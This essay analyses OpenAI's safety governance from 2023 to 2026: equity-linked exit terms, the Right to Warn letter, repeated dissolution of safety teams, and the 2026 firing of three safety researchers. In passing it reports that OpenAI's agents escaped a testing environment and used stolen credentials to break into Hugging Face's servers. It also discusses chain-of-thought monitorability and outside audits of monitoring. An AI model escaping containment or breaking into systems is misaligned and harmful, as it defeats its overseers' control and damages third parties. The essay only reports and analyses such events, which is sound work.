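Tender offers can also give staff a financial reason to support the leadership, without any threat. When the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, OpenAI was about to complete a tender offer for employees' shares that valued the company at some $86 billion. *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that three former employees who had planned to sell now expected no sale or a lower price. About 95 percent of staff signed a letter calling on the board to resign.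 Altman returned within days, and the sale went ahead.

Staff had other reasons to want Altman back, including loyalty and fear for the company's survival, and nobody can say how many signed because of the sale. But in Tirole's terms, the owner was trying to remove the agent just when staff stood to lose a great deal of money if the owner succeeded.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would develop AI responsibly. He understood from the paperwork and his exchanges with the company that he would lose his vested units after 60 days if he did not sign the exit agreement. He thought hard about it with his wife and refused to sign. In a forum thread started by simeon_c, he estimated that the units were about 85 percent of his family's net worth and, when asked, confirmed this meant they had $15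 left for every $85 they gave up.

The inequality for a staff member who objects, p × V > q × (E + F), also applies to Kokotajlo's choice. He had already resigned, so refusing put no further salary at risk and F is zero. E is the value of his vested units, which is 85 if his family's total wealth is 100. The paperwork made losing them look nearly certain, so q is about 1. Here p is the chance that his freedom to speak would change something important, and V is what he would pay for that change.

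On these terms, refusing is worthwhile only if p × V is above 85. If p was 5 percent, V had to exceed 1,700, or 17 times everything the family owned. But V is an amount of the employee's own money, so it could hardly exceed 100 unless he counted on large future earnings. Even if V was 100, p would have to be above 85 percent. Kokotajlo didn't expect p to be that high. He wrote that he wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say about OpenAI, only that he wanted to remain able to criticize it.

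By this calculation, he should have signed, as most departing employees did. He seems to have refused largely on principle, since he told OpenAI he could not sign because he thought the policy was unethical. That kind of motive doesn't weaken when p is small. But it is rare, and a company that relies on financial pressure can tolerate a few people who have it, as long as they don't attract attention.

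Kokotajlo attracted attention, and in the end he kept his equity and his freedom to criticize. Lawrence Lessig, a lawyer who represented him without charge, later referred to the restoration of his equity. The confidentiality agreement Kokotajlo signed on joining OpenAI still applied, so he could give his opinion of the company but not reveal its secrets. He said at the time that he did not know whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

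### May 2024

Vox published its first report on May 17, as OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI systems, was breaking up. The next day, Altman said in a post quoted by Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He added that the provision should never have been in any document and that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier and took the blame for the delay.

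On May 22 Vox published the documents. Kwon had signed a separation letter stating that departing employees had to sign the release within 60 days to keep their vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation documents in April 2023, and his name appeared three times on the signature page.

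Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know. His signatures are strong evidence that he had the chance to know, but chief executives sometimes sign long legal documents without reading them closely. Kwon's position is harder to defend, because the letter he signed was short and stated the condition plainly. Altman's claim that OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested equity may well be true, because the threat had worked on nearly everyone and the company had little need to carry it out.

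OpenAI apologized again on May 22 and announced that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork. It also said it would release former employees from existing ones, except where the promise was mutual. The wording of the emails that followed varied. OpenAI told William Saunders, a former employee, that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, and told Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, that it "is releasing" him. Schlatter at first kept quiet about the release because he was still obliged not to reveal that the agreement had existed. He asked for permission to mention it, and OpenAI agreed.

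A promise by email is weaker than a new contract. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee working at METR, which tests AI models, pointed out that her agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides. Still, the release seems to have been broad. Vox reporter Kelsey Piper said that about half a dozen former employees she had spoken to beforehand all later told her that OpenAI had released them. She saw no sign that the company had released only a favored group.

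### The complaint to the SEC, and Anthropic's clauses

In July 2024 anonymous whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the company had made staff waive their right to government payments for whistleblowing. According to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024), they wanted the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement. US Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on August 1 that the agreements might be stopping employees from making legally protected reports to regulators.

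The complaint covered employment and severance agreements as well as the exit terms that Vox had exposed, and it focused mainly on how they affected reports to the government. Someone who was free to criticize OpenAI in a newspaper could still have waived the right to a reward for reporting it to a regulator.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote on the forum LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had never tied them to vested equity, but had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had been removing them since June and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. So an employee who left Anthropic and refused to sign could lose severance pay but would keep their vested equity.

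### "Right to Warn"

On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". Eleven of the 13 had worked at OpenAI. The four who were still there signed anonymously, and the only current employee of any company to give a name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles:

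1. Companies make no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and do not use vested equity to punish such criticism.
2. Companies provide a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organization.
3. Companies support open criticism and let staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Companies do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

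The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law misses many AI risks because it mostly protects reports of illegal acts, and no law yet covers those risks. Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI employee who signed, added that the public relies on the companies' voluntary safety promises. An employee who sees a company break one of these promises may be able to report it only to that company.

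Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, supported some form of whistleblower protection but called the letter a serious error. He argued that confidential information from a leading AI company could be "outright dangerous" in the wrong hands, and that the letter would let safety staff release it on their own judgment. He also thought it would damage trust at work, because product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if those staff might later expose the launch. This would lower p in the inequality, because advisers who are kept uninformed have little chance of changing a decision.

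Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that product staff had asked for her views on launches, even though they knew she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience counters part of Achiam's argument, but it involved objections made inside the company. Colleagues might be less open with someone who claimed a right to publish what they said.

Achiam's charge that the letter gave staff "carte blanche" was too strong. The signatories accepted that staff should avoid unnecessary disclosure and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed. If none did, they wanted staff to be free to go public, but the letter didn't specify who would judge whether a process was adequate or had failed. In practice the employee would decide, which is what worried Achiam. Zvi agreed that the last principle went too far and preferred an honor system, in which someone who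 sees an extreme danger breaks the rules and accepts the consequences. That would limit leaks, but warnings would then depend on people willing to give up as much as Kokotajlo was.

### The terms in 2026

OpenAI changed its rules on share sales a month after the exit terms became public. CNBC (2024) reported in late June that former employees would have the same sales limits as current staff, and that those who had joined competitors could take part. Current staff would still come first if holders wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy.

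The sales have since grown. In October 2025 more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion in shares, and about 75 of them sold the new maximum of $30 million each, according to the news site Parameter. In August 2026 OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion in shares from current and former staff at a company valuation of $852 billion, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*.

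OpenAI also cut the wait before a new employee's first equity vests from 12 months to six in April 2025, and ended it that December, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Nusca (2025) reported in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* that the change was meant to encourage new staff to take risks without fear of being fired before they received any equity. OpenAI was competing for recruits and probably had product risks in mind, but the same protection helps new safety testers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024, said he was dismissed just before his waiting period ended. By his account, OpenAI offered him the equity, worth close to $1 million, if he signed the exit documents, and he refused.

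OpenAI's main public commitments on exit terms are still those it made in May 2024, not to cancel vested equity and not to include a non-disparagement clause in its standard paperwork. Hilton said OpenAI had also withdrawn a clause in its joining agreements under which anyone it fired for "cause", including breach of confidentiality, could lose their vested equity.

Andrew Ho, a researcher, left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months. The next morning he advised former colleagues to sell shares when they could, arguing that the leading AI companies were overvalued. He held about $700,000 in vested shares, a large part of his net worth. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘I’m just stuck’* that Ho could not sell them until OpenAI had gone public and a further lockup period had passed. Ho criticized his former employer's valuation immediately and publicly, which the old clause would have made very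 risky. But his criticism was about money, and a complaint about an unsafe model could involve confidential information.

Removing the clause helped departing employees most, but it also restored some of the value of vesting for staff who stay. In the earlier invented example, full vesting left a tester with much less to lose by objecting, but only because a dismissed tester kept vested shares. If the tester had expected OpenAI to use its old power to cancel those shares, full vesting would not have reduced the expected loss.

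Unvested equity still gives staff a reason to stay quiet. OpenAI still decides when to hold a tender offer, and it gives current staff priority over former staff if too many people want to sell.

Barnes thought that other pressures had always mattered more than the clause. She had sold all her OpenAI equity in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work, and could not recall fear of a financial penalty ever affecting her decisions. In her experience, researchers held back criticism mainly because of confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power and a wish to be seen as neutral experts. A company could become less keen to collaborate with a critic, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still worked there. This is one person's account, and she had a new career outside the company. An employee whose savings were nearly all in OpenAI units might have worried more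 about the clause.

If OpenAI went public, staff could eventually sell vested shares without waiting for the company to arrange a sale. In September 2026 Altman said that OpenAI would not go public that year, according to SmartAsset.

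## OpenAI's successive safety teams, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's exit agreements put pressure on people who had decided to leave. Safety staff who stayed worried instead about the company repeatedly breaking up their teams. It closed three safety units between May 2024 and early 2026, and in August 2026 the Financial Times reported the end of a fourth, which OpenAI denies. Most of these units' leaders held the post for less than 18 months, and outsiders often can't tell whom they reported to.

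| Team | Task | Head and time in post | Head answered to | Reason given for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, July 2023 to May 2024 | Research on controlling AI smarter than people | Ilya Sutskever (active for about 4 months) and Jan Leike (10 months) | Unclear; Sutskever sat on the board until November 2023 | OpenAI moved the work into its wider research arm |
| AGI Readiness, to October 2024 | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for human-level AI | Miles Brundage, start date unclear | Advised executives and the board | Brundage left to work independently |
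| Mission Alignment, September 2024 to early 2026 | Keeping the company's work in line with its mission | Joshua Achiam, about 16 months | Sam Altman | Routine reorganization |
| Preparedness, from October 2023 | Measuring and limiting catastrophic risks | Aleksander Mądry, about 9 months | Unclear | OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning |
| Preparedness | Same | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, about 8 months | Unclear | He wanted to do hands-on work again |
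| Preparedness | Same | Dylan Scandinaro, from February 2026 | Unclear | Streamlining, in the disputed press account |
| Safety Systems | Training models to behave safely, and testing them | Johannes Heidecke, about 2 years | Unclear | Merger of safety with research, July 2026 |

### Superalignment and the promised 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder who was then chief scientist and a board member, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team a share of its computing power, "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

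OpenAI's Superalignment team never got the 20 percent of the company's computing power it was promised, according to about half a dozen people who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. They said the team drew on the company's ordinary computing budget, which leaders reassessed every quarter, and that its share was far below 20 percent. The team could ask for more between budget meetings, but leaders routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. Both were also responsible for other work that needed the same chips.

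One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. The possible readings differ enormously. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and the company's total capacity then tripled every year (an invented rate).

| Reading of the promise | Units due by May 2024 | Share of OpenAI's total capacity in the fourth year |
|---|---|---|
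| 20 units every year | About 17 | 0.7% |
| 5 units every year | About 4 | 0.2% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 units | Less than 1 | 0.6% |

The New Yorker later reported that the team got only about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. If that means 1 to 2 percent of the July 2023 capacity, the team received at most 1.7 units in its ten months. That is a tenth of what it was due on the most generous reading and well under half on the middle one, but it is enough on the last, which lets the company provide almost all the compute in the final year. It would therefore be hard to prove that OpenAI had broken the literal terms of its promise by May 2024, when the team was gone but more than three years remained. Few people who read the announcement, though, would have guessed that it could be read that way.

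Even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, the team would have received less computing power than the announcement suggested. OpenAI based the promise on the chips it had in 2023, so the team's share of the company's total would have shrunk as the company grew.

Leike resigned in May 2024, within days of Sutskever. He wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying he had disagreed with the leadership over its core priorities for quite some time. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and giving them other work.

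Five of Kahn's sources said that the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then lost his board seat. Another said that it had existed from the start. If so, it did not begin as punishment for Sutskever's vote. The sources agreed that he was the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over chips. The team's budget therefore depended on his standing with the leadership, and he never came back to work after Altman's return.

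These sources were anonymous, and people whose team lost its funding have reason to be aggrieved. But they disagreed about the timing, which makes a coordinated story less likely, and Leike complained of the shortage under his own name. The shortage doesn't show bad faith, either. Chips were scarce, and OpenAI's leaders may have thought testing the next model was a better use of them than research on systems that did not exist. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, more or less said so when they replied to Leike, putting more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work.

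A ring-fenced budget, which the leadership being checked cannot cut or redirect, is meant to guard against this kind of change of mind. OpenAI's promise included none of the necessary protections. It set no quarterly minimum and no hardware standard, and a team that lost an argument with the head of research could not appeal to anyone else.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage had been at OpenAI for more than six years when he resigned in October 2024. He was its senior advisor on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any mental task about as well as a person, and he advised executives and the board. His earlier team had started OpenAI's program of outside testers who try to make models misbehave, and had pushed forward the company's first system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

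Brundage's account, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, is unusually mild for a safety resignation. He thought it reasonable for a company to restrict what its researchers publish, and had helped write OpenAI's rules, but the restrictions had become too much for him. He had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought they needed to do. He also wanted to be less biased, because he found it hard to be impartial about an organization while working closely with its people every day. He wrote that outsiders are right to question policy ideas from people with a financial interest. He was sure that some bias had affected his own work, and safety employees rarely describe such cultural capture in themselves.

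He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree. He still advised most people who could work there to do so.

Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, suggests another reason for Brundage's departure. OpenAI had gradually narrowed his job as it hired senior policy staff, many with political experience, and his economics group was about to move under the new chief economist. Meyer admits that this is conjecture. OpenAI offered Brundage funding, computing credits and early access to models for his new work outside the company. He had not decided whether to accept, because he feared that doing so could compromise his independence or the appearance of it.

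OpenAI spread the rest of the team across other groups. Rosie Campbell, a close colleague of Brundage, resigned soon afterward. Futurism reports that his exit and the end of the team prompted her decision, and that she had been "unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year". Around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August, according to Meyer. Fortune (2024) lists eight of them, including the cofounder John Schulman.

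Some of Brundage's projects went to Mission Alignment, a new team under Joshua Achiam, who had attacked the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024. Altman had announced Achiam's post that September, in a note to staff about a change of leadership. Achiam was to report directly to Altman and work across the company to keep it on course for its mission. OpenAI dissolved the team after about 16 months, called the change routine, and made Achiam its chief futurist. Access to the chief executive can help an adviser win arguments, but it doesn't protect the adviser's team if the chief executive loses interest in it.

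### Preparedness and its first two heads

Preparedness was the OpenAI safety team whose task was closest to decisions about releasing models. The company founded it in October 2023 to assess whether its models could cause catastrophes, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon, and to design ways of containing them. Its first head was Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

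OpenAI moved Mądry to research on AI reasoning in July 2024 without a public announcement. Days later, US senators wrote to Altman about safety at the company. A former senior employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and its economics, that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him, while Tejal Patwardhan, who had graduated from Harvard in 2020, ran the team day to day.

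Candela led OpenAI's work on catastrophic risk for about eight months. In April 2025 he announced on LinkedIn that he had become an intern on a healthcare team, because years of management had taken him too far from writing code. He had stepped down about three weeks earlier, and OpenAI had not told the public. There is no sign that anyone forced him out.

A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had moved all safety governance to the Safety Advisory Group, then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, and had distributed the preparedness work across several teams. The group's leadership would rotate every year, to balance continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives". Turnover was also high among the staff on the board's Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, its members included Mądry, Schulman and three other senior staff. By April 2025, only two of the five,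 the head of security and the chief scientist, still had similar jobs at the company.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that same week without a safety report, saying it was not advanced enough to need one. It had also released Deep Research, a tool for searching the web, weeks before publishing the tool's safety report. The Financial Times had just reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, which the company called an unfair description. Reorganizing the team may not have caused these lapses. Meyer had reported similarly rushed testing in 2024, when Preparedness still had its own head and staff got nine days to test GPT-4o.

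### The 2026 reorganizations

OpenAI seems to have had no head of Preparedness for about ten months before it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, around the time it dissolved Mission Alignment. A recruit from a rival has some advantages in checking a company's safety work. Scandinaro owed no earlier promotions to OpenAI's executives, and someone whom two leading companies have wanted to hire could probably find a good job elsewhere.

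Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in July. He had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and had held the post since 2024. His work included the tests for dangerous capabilities. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Stan notes that OpenAI had now placed its safety organization under a research leader twice in under two years.

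Later that month, OpenAI shut the Preparedness team and divided its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, the Financial Times reported in August. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of a public share sale, and nobody seems to have lost a job.

OpenAI disputed the Financial Times report, which the newspaper did not withdraw. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin, who had repeated the story without asking the company for comment. The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all of whom reported to Jain, "our head of safety".

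In both accounts, separate people are in charge of separate risks, but the accounts differ over whether those people still form a team. In its statement, OpenAI named Jain as the person above them and did not mention a head of Preparedness. The company had similarly told Obsolete in April 2025 that the work was already spread across several teams. OpenAI may have rebuilt a central team under Scandinaro and then dispersed it again, or the name "Preparedness" may have referred to a loose group of specialists all along.

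OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, also left in August, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*. Gizmodo had already compared safety leadership at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers. The joke is fair, but staff across OpenAI turn over quickly or are very new. David Robinson, who resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years, described himself as among its longest-serving employees. Senior safety researchers also have good jobs to go to (Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic), so some would have left even a company that treated them well. Showing that safety heads leave unusually fast would require comparing their tenures with those of OpenAI's heads of product or research, and no such comparison seems to exist.

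### Robinson's essay

Robinson had led the transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and overseen the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He probably knew more than almost any other employee about what the company tested and what it told the public. He gave his reasons for leaving in The Atlantic on October 3.

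He argued that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", releasing products and improving the safeguards when something went wrong. He wrote that this method "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026, quoting TechCrunch). His main example was the attack on Hugging Face.

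Robinson called his colleagues smart and hardworking, and blamed the rush from one launch to the next rather than carelessness or dishonesty. According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), he wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where slow planning and several layers of backup keep a single human mistake from becoming a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote.

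An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. The spokesperson also said the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Robinson left around the time OpenAI dismissed three other safety researchers, but Bot Mutiny found no reported link between the events.

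His criticism is about pace, whereas Leike's was that a team lacked resources. More chips would help a safety team little if the launch schedule left too little time to use them.

### Safety work inside model development

OpenAI has a real argument for placing safety staff among the people who build its models. It once expected AGI to arrive suddenly, so it made sense to have a separate team preparing for that moment. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. In a 2025 statement quoted in Zvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company wrote that experience with each system teaches it how to make the next one safe. On this view, researchers who study safety apart from the current models are studying the wrong thing. Altman and Brockman made a similar case in 2024, calling for a "very tight feedback loop". Some outsiders were sympathetic, including Holmes in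 *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, though Holmes also thought critics had good reason to doubt that safety would get enough priority.

Brundage objected that the 2025 statement nudged OpenAI toward releasing a model unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Safety staff can seldom meet that standard before a release. Robinson's point about growing failures adds to Brundage's concern, because a company can learn from its mistakes only while it can recover from them.

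The other main objection, which Constantin raised over Preparedness, is that no single team now sees all the risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI would delay a model with a 5 percent chance of causing a severe incident. Three specialists each study a different kind of risk and estimate a 3 percent chance of a severe incident from it. None of them has grounds to ask for a delay, but if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one severe incident is 8.7 percent. Real risks also interact. The Hugging Face attack combined an escape with a break-in, so specialists in hacking and containment would each have seen only part of the danger.

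OpenAI can answer that Jain and the Safety Advisory Group bring its separate safety work together, and that may be true. A central team doesn't guarantee this either. One former employee, who worked there while OpenAI still had teams dedicated to safety, told Obsolete in April 2025 that safety information had been so "siloed" that they could never tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it.

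The more serious weakness is that Glaese, who settles disagreements about delays, is also responsible for research. Under the July arrangement, a specialist who wants a delay has to persuade Jain, who then has to persuade Glaese. If Glaese decides against it, the chief executive and the board may never learn that anyone asked. In Tirole's terms, the supervisor now reports to the owner through the agent. OpenAI's argument for keeping safety researchers close to developers is much stronger for helping to build a safer model than for judging whether it is safe enough to release. The company could keep safety researchers among the developers and have a separate group, with its own route to the board, judge the result.

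In the week that Robinson resigned, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests, as Constantin reported. This is some evidence in OpenAI's favor, since it shows that tests could still stop a launch under the merged structure. But it was one decision, made while OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny over Hugging Face, and a similar decision under less scrutiny would be stronger evidence.

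### What fixed terms or board approval would have changed

A fixed term would have made only a limited difference, because most of these heads left of their own accord. Leike and Brundage resigned, and Candela says he chose to go back to coding. Mądry is the clearest exception. A three-year term from October 2023 would have let him stay until October 2026, through the loss of half the safety staff and the attack on Hugging Face. He could still have resigned, but OpenAI could not have moved him on its own initiative.

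Members of the Safety Advisory Group serve renewable one-year terms, so a member who wants to stay has to satisfy the leadership every year. A single long term without renewal would remove that pressure, but it would sometimes keep a poor head in place for years. It would also have to come with resources, since the leadership could refuse Leike chips even though he kept his post until he resigned.

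Some banks need their board's consent to remove a chief risk officer. A similar rule at OpenAI would have had more effect if it had also covered closing a safety team or changing its reporting line, because the leadership more often dissolved the team than dismissed its head. Under this broader rule, someone would have had to tell the board in May 2024 how much of the promised 20 percent of compute Superalignment had received. In July 2026 the board would have had to ask who would combine the findings on different risks once Preparedness had no head.

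The board might have approved every change. Several directors who had voted to fire Altman were gone by 2024, and Tech Brew describes their replacements as Altman's allies. The decision would naturally have fallen to the Safety and Security Committee, which Altman left in September 2024 and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, has chaired since. Even a compliant committee would have needed a written reason and a vote, and the vote would have settled whether OpenAI had closed the Preparedness team.

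## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, October 2026

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company says they broke its rules on sensitive information. The three say this was a pretext, and that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. On October 8, they published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which put their side to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

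Two of the three researchers had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, looking for information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI then gave two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, six days of access, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026).

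### The accusations and the researchers' answers

The three had worked together before they joined OpenAI's safety staff. In July 2025 they co-authored a paper with researchers from across the industry, arguing that companies should preserve the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many AI models write out before they answer. People or other software can read this text for signs that a model is about to misbehave. Companies can lose this ability, known as monitorability, by changing how they build or train models. A company that gives it up may gain an advantage over its rivals, so protecting it means talking to people at other companies.

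Korbak, who had earlier worked at Anthropic, studied why the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor, and he was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the account of the dismissal he posted on X. He said that OpenAI's head of safety called him to a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He said the only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, and that nobody told him which messages were at fault or put anything in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He and his colleagues add in their letter that OpenAI was still working out its policies during the investigation, and that he made every effort to follow them as they stood.

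Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, an independent group that tests AI models for deception. At OpenAI he tested models for misaligned behavior, took part in the Hugging Face investigation, and worked on commitments between AI companies to keep their models monitorable. He says OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been talking too much to outside safety organizations. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. The researchers say that board members and senior executives knew about his work with other companies, that he checked in with his managers throughout, and that he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

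Balesni accepts that he shared materials with outsiders. The dispute is over whether anything left in them was sensitive and whether his managers' approval covered it.

Wang interned at OpenAI in 2019 and returned in 2025 after leading a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. She helped run OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. More than a thousand employees of AI companies, 394 of them at OpenAI, signed an open letter in July calling for pacing.

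OpenAI told Wang it was firing her for accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox with nothing to distinguish them from her own. She says that when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

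Wang's case fits least well with the idea that OpenAI fired all three researchers for talking to outside evaluators, because the accusation against her doesn't involve evaluators. Her case is also the easiest to check, because if her account is right, OpenAI's records should contain her requests to IT and her message to the executive.

The researchers also responded to two rumors. Korbak and colleagues deny being the source for a September 1 article on the news site The Information, which reported concerns about whether people could monitor the newest Astra model. They say the article damaged their own efforts to agree on limits with other companies. The second rumor, inside OpenAI, was about someone sharing a board-level memo. They say nobody had raised the rumor with them, and they believe it rests on a mistaken assumption.

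### OpenAI's account

OpenAI has said little about what the three did. In an October 9 post quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it wrote that a "thorough investigation" found they had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and, ABC News reported, denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

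OpenAI also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter. One of these was that OpenAI should set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. It is hard to agree with that and also maintain that the three broke clear policies. OpenAI could reply that its rules on handling information were clear even if its rules on working with evaluators were not, but Korbak's and Balesni's work involved both.

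According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), a Wall Street Journal investigation published on October 22 found that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, on Signal, a messaging app. OpenAI did not approve of Signal for such conversations, but said its use was not the only reason for the firings. The headline of Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) could suggest that it was.

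Greenblatt worked at the time for Redwood Research, one of the two groups OpenAI had invited to investigate, so contact with him was not suspicious in itself. METR and Redwood had also spent three weeks that summer testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system. The disappearing messages are more awkward for the researchers. Many people use them for ordinary privacy, but a company investigating a leak will ask why an employee discussed its business in messages that delete themselves. The messages may also hurt OpenAI's case. If they are gone, the company may be unable to show that anyone sent Greenblatt a secret, and would be left with the lesser charge of using the wrong app.

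On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman about what they called the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested a promise that it would not fire staff who share safety information. They set a deadline of November 13, and OpenAI does not seem to have published a reply.

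The public doesn't know what information was at issue. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If that means the layout of its computer systems, the information could help an attacker, and OpenAI had good reason to guard it in a year when its own agents were breaking into other organizations. OpenAI hasn't published the policies the researchers allegedly broke, so outsiders can't tell whether they existed in writing at the time. The public also doesn't know who made the decision to dismiss the researchers, or whether the Safety and Security Committee saw the evidence.

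### Why a confidentiality rule can serve as a pretext

Safety staff handle some of a company's most sensitive information, such as how its models fail and how its defenses work, and they often need outsiders' help to interpret it. To investigate the Hugging Face incident, METR had to learn a good deal about OpenAI's systems, and someone had to decide, many times a day, how much to tell METR.

If a company has a strict written rule but enforces it loosely, most people who do this work well will eventually break it. The company can then dismiss almost any of them and give a true reason, and even an honest investigation would find a violation.

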